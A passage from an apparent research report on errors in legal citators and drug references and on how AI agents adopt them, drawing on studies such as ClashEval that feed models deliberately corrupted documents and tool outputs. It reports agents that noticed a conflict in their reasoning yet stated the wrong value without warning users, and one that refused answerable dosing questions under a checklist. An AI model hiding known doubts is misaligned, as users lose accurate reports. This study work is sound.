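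If the judge writes that the Supreme Court overruled the case, a careful editor can choose "overruling recognized by", and the case will get its red signal after all. But judges often leave this out because they assume readers know the history. An editor who checks the database for background will find only that the Supreme Court distinguished the case, and may then record the trial judge's refusal to follow it as mild disagreement. Editors may correct or repeat the first mistake each time a later opinion cites the case.

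The error can also affect cases that the Supreme Court never mentioned. KeyCite's "Overruling Risk" warning, described earlier, depends on a correct record of which precedents courts have overruled. If the database labels an overruled case as merely distinguished, nothing triggers the warning for decisions that rely on that case, and there may be dozens of them.

Researchers have also used citator labels to grade AI tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of leading AI legal research tools, included 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another, with an answer key taken from a dataset of Shepard's labels. If a label was wrong, a tool that had read the opinion correctly would have lost the point. That risk was probably small, because Shepard's did very well in the one careful test of its labels on Supreme Court opinions.

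### The evidence in favour of Shepard's

That test was by Spriggs and Hansford (2000), in *Measuring Legal Change*. Political scientists had begun to use Shepard's labels to study how the law changes, and the two researchers wanted to know whether the labels were good enough. They tested the stages of labelling separately:

| Stage | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the citation | All 300 citations in 25 randomly chosen Supreme Court opinions | Shepard's had missed none |
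| Deciding whether it amounts to treatment | 252 cases citing 25 randomly chosen Supreme Court decisions | Quite reliable, as measured by kappa |
| Choosing the label | 602 randomly chosen treatments, which the researchers labelled again using Shepard's training manual | Reliable for every label, though more so for some than others |

Hellyer's 33% looks inconsistent with this result because the two studies measured different things. Spriggs and Hansford tested whether outsiders who followed Shepard's own manual would reach the same label. Such agreement shows that the editors apply their rules consistently, while Hellyer tested whether the label described the opinion correctly. For the 602 treatments, Spriggs and Hansford also started from labels that Shepard's had already assigned, so that part of their test could not detect omissions.

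The studies also looked at different kinds of opinions. The political scientists studied the Supreme Court's treatment of its own precedents, which editors presumably read more carefully than any other opinions. Hellyer's sample mostly paired an appeals court's decisions with later opinions from any court that cited them, including unpublished ones. Shepard's could easily be reliable for the Supreme Court and much less reliable elsewhere. Hellyer's sample is the closer match for an agent that mostly researches routine state or federal cases.

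Spriggs and Hansford also warned that a consistent label can mislead. In their later article, they read every opinion in their data that Shepard's had marked as questioning a precedent and removed nine in which the Supreme Court had merely noted that Congress or an earlier decision had already overturned the precedent. Those labels may have been correct by Shepard's definition, which covers reports of an overruling, but a reader could think the later court itself doubted the precedent. The label "distinguished" can seem more serious than it is. Shepard's counts it as negative, but two of its editors told the researchers that it was relatively unimportant.

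### Objections to Hellyer's study

Hellyer showed his results to the three publishers before publication and responded to their criticisms in the article. He set ambiguous relationships aside, and where more than one label was reasonable he accepted any of them. Of the 239 relationships that Demir and Canbaz used, 46 had more than one acceptable label. His method therefore allows for some differences of judgement, but a publisher can still object that one librarian's reading has no more authority than a professional editor's.

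His main reply was that the citators contradict one another, whether or not anyone trusts his readings. For almost 90% of the negative labels he reviewed, at least one citator conflicted with another, yet none of the citators had marked any label as open to interpretation. He argued that citators can't be both reliable and idiosyncratic, and that if the conflicts are only differences of opinion, the publishers are presenting opinions as facts.

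The reply is effective against a publisher that advertises certainty, but it offers too stark a choice. A citator could be reliable about overrulings and idiosyncratic about whether a judge criticised a case or merely questioned it. Some of the 304 conflicts may also reflect different thresholds for recording a mild distinction, much as Lexicomp lists interactions that Micromedex leaves out. Different thresholds don't explain the four overruled cases, because no reasonable threshold would lead a citator to record an overruling as something milder.

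Kirschenfeld ended his article by inviting LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters to criticise his work and to support their advertising with verifiable studies and public data. LexisNexis has since published comparisons of its own.

### LexisNexis's comparisons with KeyCite

LexisNexis has run these comparisons every year since 2021. For the latest, LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), researchers searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" and took the first 1,000 results that were in both companies' databases. They recorded the signal that each citator showed:

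| Signal | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| No longer good law (red) | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Validity questioned (orange) | 0.8% | Not used |
| Some or possible negative treatment (yellow) | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Positive treatment (green) | 24.5% | Not used |
| Analysis available (blue) | 47.6% | Not used |
| No signal | 1.3% | 77.3% |

Shepard's gave a signal for 98.7% of the cases, and KeyCite for 22.7%. Nearly all of the gap comes from Shepard's green and blue signals, which have no KeyCite equivalent. If we count only warnings, the figures are 26.6% for Shepard's and 22.7% for KeyCite. Blue signals, which appeared on almost half the cases, mean that a later court discussed the case without treating it positively or negatively.

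A green signal may well help a lawyer choose between authorities, but it has no bearing on accuracy. LexisNexis nonetheless called Shepard's "3x more accurate" in an advertisement for a free trial. The advertisement cited an earlier comparison in which Shepard's flagged 94.4% of cases and KeyCite 27.2%. A citator could put a red flag on every case and still be wrong about many of them.

LexisNexis also points out that the two citators identify bad law at nearly identical rates. But the 26 red signals in Shepard's and 24 in KeyCite could be on largely the same cases or on entirely different ones. The researchers had both sets of signals and could easily have reported how many cases were red in both. Kirschenfeld chose 116 cases because KeyCite gave them only a yellow flag, and Shepard's gave 52 of them a red signal, partly because it had picked up related appeals that KeyCite had not. In the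 2025 comparison, which used insurance and construction cases, LexisNexis found slightly more red flags in KeyCite (3.5%) than in Shepard's (3.2%). Neither year's figures show which citator was right about any case.

*Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* (Hay, 2024) reports that LexisNexis's April 2024 research found 114 cases in which KeyCite gave inaccurate treatment and Shepard's gave accurate treatment. Hay doesn't report how many cases the researchers examined or how many errors they found in Shepard's, and LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, decided which treatments were accurate. A list of KeyCite's errors doesn't show that Shepard's makes fewer, and given Hellyer's study, the same effort would probably produce a similar list for Shepard's.

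Hay's account of where KeyCite failed is more believable. The errors seemed to cluster in cases that required legal judgement, which agrees with Hellyer's finding that all three citators were weakest at interpretation. Hay attributes Shepard's advantage to greater human involvement and a 29-step editorial process, but the number of steps doesn't measure how many errors get through.

### Citators built with AI

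Several companies, including vLex, Paxton, Descrybe and Midpage, now offer citators that rely on language models to interpret opinions. In September 2026, Filevine, which sells case management software to law firms, promoted its own citator by claiming that Westlaw and Lexis were no longer the state of the art.

A lawyer using Filevine's citator highlights a passage instead of looking up a whole case. The system searches its collection of opinions in two ways, by following citations and by looking for similar reasoning. It passes likely conflicts to language models, which produce a report rating the severity of each one. A single analysis can involve tens of thousands of calls to a model, according to TechBuzz (2026). The similarity search can in principle find a later decision that contradicts an earlier one without citing it, which a search that only follows citations would miss.

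Filevine (2026) reports that its citator caught all 14 such "silent" negative treatments in a test set, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. The result is impressive if it holds up, but 14 cases is a small sample. A tool that misses one in five such treatments would still catch all 14 about 4% of the time.

It is also unclear what the older citators missed. To find overrulings for its early tests, Filevine looked for opinions in which a later court said that one earlier decision had overruled another. Shepard's or KeyCite could have flagged the overruled case because of such an opinion, without linking it to the decision that overruled it. In that case, a lawyer would still have received a warning. Filevine's announcement does not list the cases or the signals they carried.

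Filevine told TechBuzz that its tool found about 94% of the ordinary overrulings on which Westlaw and Lexis already agreed. Those are presumably the easier ones to find, and the figure implies that the tool missed about 6% of them. The tests were small and internal, and they give no rate of false alarms, which could be high for a system that looks for conflict between opinions that never cite each other.

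Filevine confirmed to Legaltech Monitor that a lawyer who checks only one passage of a long opinion might not learn that a higher court had reversed the case on a different holding. Its chief executive thought highlighting the full opinion would probably catch the reversal but said the company had not tested this.

Coverage is another possible weakness, because a citator can't analyse an opinion it doesn't have. Filevine draws mainly on CourtListener, the free archive, and adds licensed material. In August 2025, Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener for the later opinions in Hellyer's 329 relationships and retrieved 239, or 73%. Some were missing because the archive did not hold them, and others because Hellyer's list identified them by LexisNexis's own citation numbers. Filevine's licensed material may fill many of these gaps.

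Filevine's largest published test concerns a companion tool that checks whether the cases in a brief exist and support what the lawyer wrote. The company ran it on 68 federal filings in which judges had already found suspect citations, and the tool flagged 38.2% of the 2,073 citations for review. The test did not include a set of sound briefs, which would have shown how often the tool flags good citations.

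Demir and Canbaz came closest to independently testing the underlying method. They asked four general-purpose language models to label the 239 relationships and scored the answers against Hellyer's. With five broad categories, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. With the detailed labels that citators use, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best, at 67.7%.

Those scores are less impressive than they look because the sample is so lopsided. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 21 of the 30 relationships in which a later court had overruled or reversed the case or recognised that another court had done so. The researchers also measured how serious the mistakes were on a five-point scale, on which confusing an overruling with a neutral citation counts as a four-point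 error. The best model's average error was about 0.4 points across all its answers, or nearly two points per wrong answer, which is the distance between an overruling and a distinction.

Comparing 79% with Shepard's 67% is unfair to Shepard's, because the models only had to label a relationship that someone had already found. Shepard's also had to find the citation, and omissions lowered its score. On the other hand, the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The products on sale also do more than send one question to one model.

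One type of mistake may be harder to remove because it involves deciding which case a judge is criticising. In *Kail v. Heckler*, which Hellyer judged neutral, a later court corrected a claimant who had read the decision too broadly, but the model concluded that the court was narrowing the decision itself. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a related failure in models asked whether a cited case supported the paragraph citing it. Several rejected valid citations when the passage criticised or distinguished a different case. A citator with this weakness would attach warnings to sound cases, an error that was rare among the labels Hellyer checked.

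No independent test of any of the AI-built citators seems to have been published. Legaltech Monitor's reporter had not yet tried Filevine's citator when describing it in September. Filevine told TechBuzz in July that it was preparing a benchmark covering all fifty states and the federal courts, modelled partly on Hellyer's work, but Filevine would be testing its own product.

For Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, the best independent figures are therefore still Hellyer's from 2018, and all three products may have changed a good deal since. Hellyer offers his data on request, and Demir and Canbaz have published their 239 relationships, so repeating the study on the same cases would take little work. But the result would probably overstate the citators' accuracy, because the publishers saw his findings before publication and have had eight years to correct those entries. A fair repeat would need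 decisions from another court or another month, and someone to read several hundred opinions.

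## How an agent takes over an error from its reference

A wrong entry does no harm until somebody acts on it, and an agent may notice the mistake because its language model learned a good deal about medicines and court decisions in training. An agent's error rate therefore differs from that of the database it consults. The adoption rate, the share of cases in which a model gives the wrong answer that its source supplied, connects the two.

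### The error formula and the break-even point

Let *r* be the share of lookups that return a wrong entry, *a* the adoption rate, and *m* the share of correct entries on which the agent errs anyway, perhaps because it misreads the entry or applies it badly to the patient. The agent's overall error rate is then:

error rate = r·a + (1 − r)·m

If r = 5%, a = 60% and m = 3%, then 50 of 1,000 lookups return a wrong entry, and the agent adopts 30 of these. The other 950 return a correct entry, but the agent still gets about 28.5 of them wrong. That makes 58.5 errors, or 5.9%, about half of them inherited from the database. These inputs are illustrative, since r is unknown for the commercial databases and experiments give widely different values for a and m.

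An agent with no database also makes mistakes. If it errs on a share *u* of questions unaided, grounding helps only while the formula gives less than u. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the break-even point:

r = (u − m) / (a − m)

For an agent that errs 15% of the time unaided, this is 0.12/0.57, or 21%, so its database could be wrong on one lookup in five and still be worth consulting. The margin shrinks as models improve, because a better model gains less from looking things up. The table keeps m at 3%.

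| Adoption rate | Agent's error rate when r = 5% | Break-even r, unaided error 15% | Break-even r, unaided error 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 5.9% | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 7.6% | 13.0% | 2.2% |

The formula slightly underestimates the agent's error rate, because it assumes that an agent that rejects a wrong entry always finds the right answer. It also averages over easy and dangerous cases. In the earlier example, the citator mishandled 20 of 1,000 citing relationships, so r is 2%. But all 20 errors were among the 60 negative relationships, where r is 33% and the same agent would err about 22% of the time. A developer would learn more by applying the formula separately to the cases that matter most, such as contraindicated drug pairs and overruled decisions.

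### Measurements of the adoption rate

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early study whose method most later ones follow, assembled 1,294 questions with documents that answered them, then altered the answers in the documents. For 249 questions about drug doses, the documents came from Wolters Kluwer's UpToDate, and the researchers multiplied the true dose by factors between 0.1 and 10. Of the questions each model had answered correctly without a document, GPT-4o switched to the document's wrong answer on 60.8% and Claude Opus on 31.3%.

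One drug question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The UpToDate page gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o without the page answered 20 mg. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When they changed it to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 again. Across all the questions, models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer, and more often when they had been unsure of that answer.

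The wording of the prompt mattered too. GPT-4 followed the supplied document more when told to keep strictly to it than when invited to use its own judgement. Publishers therefore face a trade-off. LexisNexis's test for connectors, described earlier, is a good safeguard against invented cases, but a model that never departs from its source will also adopt every error in it, an adoption rate of 100%.

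The models in ClashEval have long been superseded, but the habit persists. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer models as agents that chose their own searches and tool calls. The researchers let each tool run normally and then altered the part of its output that contained the answer:

| Tool | Task | Typical alteration | Adoption rate | Adoption when the model knew the answer |
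|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A former German chancellor in place of the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| A second AI agent | Summarising documents | One main claim replaced with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 300 arithmetic problems | A result wrong by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The right-hand column covers only items that the model had answered correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

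Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time. On questions they could answer unaided, they adopted it 33% to 40% of the time. The illustrative 60% is therefore within the range measured for search, though somewhat high for the best models in the study.

How often an agent adopts an error depends heavily on what the model already knows. In the search test, models adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, and they adopted false claims about papers more often when the papers were published after their training data ended. Curated references exist mainly for questions that practitioners can't answer from memory, so a drug or legal agent will often consult them on the questions where it is easiest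 to mislead.

Agents can adopt errors even more often when they delegate the reading. In a harder version of the second test, agents answered questions about long documents that another agent had read for them, and they adopted a false claim from its report 94.7% of the time. The CoCounsel connection also delegates the reading, since it gives Claude a finished memo instead of the KeyCite flags. The experiment did not involve legal memos, and a lawyer can follow the Westlaw links, but Claude has little to check the memo against.

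The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the runs where these models adopted a wrong calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and included the correct value 64% to 73% of the time, but they still reported the wrong value. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained an adopted error warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, and the figure was 1.5% without it.

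The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are more sceptical of their references. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) asked agents to sort scientific papers by subject. The agents could consult a neural network that predicted each paper's subject from its text and its links to other papers. Among the Qwen2.5 models tested, the share of answers that matched the network's prediction rose from 60% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 97% for the one with 3 billion and 98% for the one with 7 billion.

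For papers whose neighbours mostly belonged to other subjects, the network's predictions were right only 30% of the time, yet the largest model still matched 97.6% of them. The tool also offered a score that indicated when a prediction was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the 7-billion-parameter model called the tool once and accepted the label without requesting the score. An agent would make the same mistake if it read a drug interaction's severity rating and skipped the evidence grade beside it.

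These are small models by current standards, and their instructions told them to consult the tools before answering. Yang and colleagues tested larger and more varied models and found that bigger ones generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. A likely explanation is that very small models often lack the ability to follow the tool, so deference first rises with ability. Beyond that point, more knowledge gives a model better grounds for doubting the tool, but the four stronger models still adopted errors at a rate that was not close to zero.

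*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models on 203 questions, each of which compared two treatments and came with the clinical trials needed to answer it. The study replaced the name of the real treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or the same, or whether the answer was uncertain.

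The models were more likely to answer "uncertain" when they saw the question without the trials. When they were given the trials, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when the treatment named was a ladder or a toxic dose of cocaine. One model reasoned that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. Even with it, no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often for the altered trials than for the originals. A model trained on medical text did no better than the others.

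Mo and colleagues asked models what the supplied studies show, so a model that reports those studies' results has arguably done what it was told. That may be why the models accepted absurd results here but usually rejected absurd answers in the search experiment, where only 12.6% adopted a completely unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Similarly, an agent that checks prescriptions will probably pass on whatever the database reports if it is asked only for the database's entry. If it is asked whether the order is safe, it has at least been told to weigh the entry against its other knowledge.

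### When a wrong source is worse than none

Most of these experiments compare a wrong source with a correct one, but finding the break-even point also requires testing the agent with no source. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the agent, its prompt and its tools the same and changed only whether a search returned the right evidence, misleading evidence or nothing.

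Answers to the main set of questions were scored by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with passages from the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. The three conditions ranked in the same order when the agents checked factual claims and, in a small trial with one model, when they used a calculator.

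These three scores give a break-even point without any need to estimate a and m separately. If a share r of questions gets misleading evidence and the rest get correct evidence, the agent's average score falls to its unaided level when:

r = (correct − none) / (correct − misleading)

For GPT-4o this is 13.1/63.0, or 21%, which happens to match the illustrative figure above. For Qwen2.5-7B it is 56%. The weaker model can tolerate a much worse source because it answers so few questions correctly on its own. Both figures come from an artificial setting in which every search for a given question goes wrong, and GPT-4o answered only 100 questions.

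Performance improved when only the first result was wrong and later searches returned correct pages, with Qwen2.5-7B recovering to 39.1. But if a curated reference contains a mistake, the agent will get the same wrong entry each time it sends the same query, until an editor corrects it.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) draws the same distinction in tests of agents that analyse data. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, alters what a tool returns but not the underlying tables, so the agent can always discover the error by looking at the original rows. In one task, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. Other alterations reverse a sign, swap the meanings of two columns or supply an outdated description of the data.

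Across 118 tasks, a GPT model in three different agent frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with unaltered tools and 59% to 67% with altered ones, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the framework. This drop understates the effect of an error that reaches the agent, because 14% to 26% of the runs with altered tools never called a tool whose output the researchers could change. On a subset of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell less, by at most 32 points on numerical tasks and 29 on the others. Agents that got a fresh attempt did much better if the second lookup was unaltered. When the researchers also altered later lookups, agents often checked their answer, received another wrong result and kept the error.

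A similar test with patient records shows why the location of the error matters. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had small open models retrieve and update information in a simulated record system. They introduced faults such as outdated results, another patient's data or a lost reply. On tasks that a model could otherwise complete, these faults made it fail 32% to 68% of the time. Adding software that reread the record and checked the patient's identity raised every model's success rate on those tasks. One version of Qwen3-8B rose from 45% to 89%, slightly above its score without faults.

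That repair works because the record contained the correct information and only the delivery failed. It would also help a drug agent that received a garbled reply, or one about the wrong medicine. But if an editor has graded a dangerous interaction as minor, an agent that rereads the entry will get the same wrong grade.

### Errors made with a correct reference

An agent that distrusted its sources would adopt fewer errors, but it would also reject correct entries. Yang and colleagues measured both effects in six models. Telling the models to compare search results with their prior knowledge cut the adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also cut accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. At those rates, the instruction does more good than harm only if more than about 30% of results are wrong, which would be unacceptable in a curated reference. Telling the models to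 verify conflicting results with further tool calls did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered adoption only to 70.0%. Retraining did little better. The most successful attempt lowered one model's adoption rate by 4.7 points and its accuracy by 1.7 points.

The value of m matters more than it may seem because most lookups return correct entries. In ClashEval, when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o and Claude Opus kept their own answer only about 4% of the time. But GPT-4o answered 13.7% of the drug-dose questions incorrectly when given the correct page, compared with 42.2% without it. Some of those errors may be due to faults in the questions, which GPT-4o had written.

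Even so, these inputs to the formula are measurements from a real drug reference. With an adoption rate a of 60.8%, the break-even point is 61%. That rate comes from questions on all six of ClashEval's subjects that the model already knew, and it would be higher for questions the model did not know. If GPT-4o adopted every wrong page, the break-even point would be 33%. In either case, a drug reference was worth having for a model that got two in five doses wrong from memory.

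Legal tools had a larger m. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, cites a preregistered test in which commercial research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It compares this with at least 58% for general-purpose models in another study. Retrieving real documents evidently helped, but wrong entries in the databases could hardly explain an error rate of 17% or more, so most of the mistakes must have arisen when the tools searched for, read or summarised the material.

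A different failure occurs when the reference is newer than the model's memory. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,709 pairs of old and revised clinical recommendations, with the supporting text from the new guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the revisions, but its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and included everything important in the revision in 77.9%.

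The errors were usually omissions, such as leaving out a restriction on which patients should get the treatment. A small model, Qwen3-4B, also kept some of the outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers, and in more than 10% when the revision had changed the strength of a recommendation. Editors of drug databases make similar revisions, for example when they raise a drug pair from "monitor" to "avoid".

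A GPT-5 model graded the answers in that study, and two clinicians checked 300 of them. The clinicians judged that 61 of the 144 answers with incomplete revisions were clinically wrong. Measured by clinical correctness, the best model's m was 8.4%. With that m, and the same r and a as in the first example, the agent would make about 11 errors in 100 lookups, eight of them when the reference entry was correct.

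DoseBench tests whether models can apply a correct reference to a patient's circumstances. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Annotators used the official product labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge because the question left out information such as the time of the last dose. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, even though each dose exceeded the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

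The researchers then put the relevant label facts in the prompt. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by a median of 3.7 percentage points, but the other results were mixed:

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No label facts | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Label facts supplied | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
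| GPT-5.4-mini | No label facts | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Label facts supplied | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |

Across the eight models, the median change in the share of prohibited doses approved was zero, and six models became worse at recognising that a question could not be answered. With a complete set of rules in view, the models seem to have been more likely to decide, even when the question lacked the facts needed to apply the rules. A checklist that told them to look for missing information made them less likely to decide. With the checklist alone, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy fell to 30.9% because it declined to decide so many answerable cases.

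DoseBench covers only two medicines, and its strict label rules would prohibit some doses that a doctor might allow. Still, the best model got a third of the questions wrong even though it was given the right facts. A better reference could not have prevented any of those errors.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) supports the same point with data from real patients. The open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed the medication of 277 patients in north-west England from their coded records, and an experienced clinician judged its reviews. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its whole assessment was correct for only 130 of the 277. Of its 178 separate failures, 25 (14%) were errors of fact. In the rest, the model acted too confidently on uncertain information, applied guidelines without regard to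 the individual patient, misunderstood how British healthcare works, or proposed an unsafe way to reach a sensible goal.

The system had no access to the British National Formulary or any other reference, so the study indicates what a reference could fix but does not measure how well the model would have used one. A lookup should have prevented the claims that Monomil XL, a heart medicine, contained clopidogrel in one case and was an opioid in another. It would not have helped a patient who was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model correctly identified that interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician objected that withholding it could cause a serious illness to return, and that the right step was to ask the specialist who had prescribed it. An accurate database entry might have made the model more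 confident in the same bad recommendation.

The only reviewer was a clinician who could see the model's output, which probably made the judgements more favourable. But if the division of failures is roughly right, a perfect reference could have prevented at most one in seven of the failures, and an imperfect one fewer.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers who study adoption plant the errors themselves, and in most of the corrupted runs described above the source was wrong every time. ClashEval states that it deliberately included far more errors than a real system would meet. This does not invalidate the measured adoption rates, because the formula applies the adoption rate *a* only to lookups that return a wrong entry, however few those are. But neither the 68% figure nor the 39-point loss estimates how often working agents go wrong.

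Real mistakes in a curated reference are also more plausible than many planted ones. A database that rates a dangerous drug pair "moderate" is off by one grade, and a citator that labels an overruling "distinguished" is using a common, legitimate term. In both ClashEval and the web search experiment, models adopted small distortions far more readily than large ones, so adoption rates for real entries could well be at the upper end of the measured range. A publisher's good reputation may raise adoption slightly. When Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results as highly reliable, six models adopted them 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% when the results were labelled as having low reliability. Adoption was almost the same whether the label named Reuters or Reddit.

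Some of the experiments are probably also too optimistic because their planted errors are unrelated to what the model learned in training. When a dose is multiplied by a fixed factor, or an invented claim is added to a summary, the model's own knowledge is an independent check. But a real error can come from the same source as the model's knowledge. If an old manufacturer's label misled the editors, the model may have read the same label, and an outdated entry may agree with equally outdated training data. The web search test came closer to real mistakes, because some of its wrong answers had once been correct, and it had the highest adoption rate of the three main tests.

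*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) suggests how this can happen in law. It tested three AI services on 60 contract law questions, ten of which depended on a 2018 amendment to India's Specific Relief Act and related recent cases. ChatGPT answered seven of the ten correctly, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, although all three scored at least 80% on the established topics of offer, acceptance and consent. The wrong answers to the ten questions tended to follow the law as it stood before the amendment. A model that relies on the old law in this way would not notice that a citator had missed the change.

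Omissions, which researchers have found in both drug databases and citators, are the hardest errors to fit into these experiments because nearly every study above changes an answer rather than removing it. Zhang and colleagues did test agents whose searches returned no evidence, but their main questions asked for a particular fact, so an empty result could not pass for an answer. In an interaction check, an empty result doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so the model might still warn of a dangerous interaction. But the agent might also take the empty result as proof that the drugs are safe together, which seems common. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that tool failures are usually silent and that agents treat an empty reply as data.

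An empty reply can have several causes besides a gap in the database. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a commercial service that accepts "part_time" as a job type but returns a success code and no results when the agent asks for "internship" or "freelance". Drug lookups also depend on matching names and codes, so an obsolete code could produce an empty reply even when the database holds the information.

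Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific databases that AI agents can query, including ClinicalTrials.gov, and confirmed 91 failures that gave the agent no warning. The most common type was missing data or fields (38 cases). Most failures arose in the interface to the database or in the software wrapped around it, before the agent interpreted the results. The agent usually told the user when a database was unavailable but often didn't mention that a list of results might be cut short. The researchers deliberately looked for failures, so their counts don't show how often an ordinary query goes wrong.

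Agents also tend to act on incomplete evidence when nothing stops them. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the necessary facts before they change anything, using 656 cases that include healthcare, legal and financial tasks. Claude Opus 5 made the right decision in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge a proposed action, but succeeded in 60.3% when it had to find the evidence itself and then take a single action. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before the evidence was complete, and in some tests they acted even though the researchers had withheld the decisive fact.

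*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes written contracts for business agents and software that labels every lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. An agent could then treat an empty result as a real negative only where the contract allows it, and whether it does should depend on how completely the source covers the subject. MediQ already provides part of the information such a rule needs, because it marks the drug pairs its editors have not yet assessed.

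Nobody seems to have published an adoption rate for missing entries in a drug database or citator. A cautious developer could assume a rate of 100%, meaning that the agent never notices an omission. At that rate, if every wrong lookup in the first example were an omission, the agent's error rate would rise from 5.9% to 7.9%. The 20 additional errors per 1,000 lookups would all be orders that the agent approved but should have held.

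## How automation can make a reference error worse

An agent that passes on a wrong entry unchanged inherits the error. It amplifies the error if it causes more harm than a professional would by using the same entry. Suppose a drug database wrongly warns against a useful combination, and 100 prescribers see the warning. If 88 override it, 12 patients go without the combination. An agent that obeyed the warning on the same 100 orders would deny the combination to all 100 patients.

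The fair comparison is with a doctor or lawyer using the same faulty database. They also make mistakes, so an agent can sometimes reduce the harm an error does. But even an agent that accepts only a modest share of the database's errors will increase the harm if the people it replaces were catching nearly all of them.

### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors dismiss most interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the published studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

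It is much less clear how often doctors are right to override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which pharmacists or doctors had checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. Hospitals switch on different alerts and reviewers apply different criteria, so an average of these figures would mean little.

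Two individual studies give enough detail to work out what an agent with a fixed rule would have done. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts over two years at a teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors had to type a reason and confirm it with a password to override an alert, yet they overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and thought the doctor needed advice in only 3.2% of those cases.

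*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, serotonin syndrome and heart damage.

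The table applies each review's results to all the overrides in that study.

| | Leuven | Harvard practices |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 38,409 | 24,849 |
| Doctors accepted the alert | 12% | 40% |
| Doctors overrode it, rightly | 85% | 41% |
| Doctors overrode it, wrongly | 3% | 19% |

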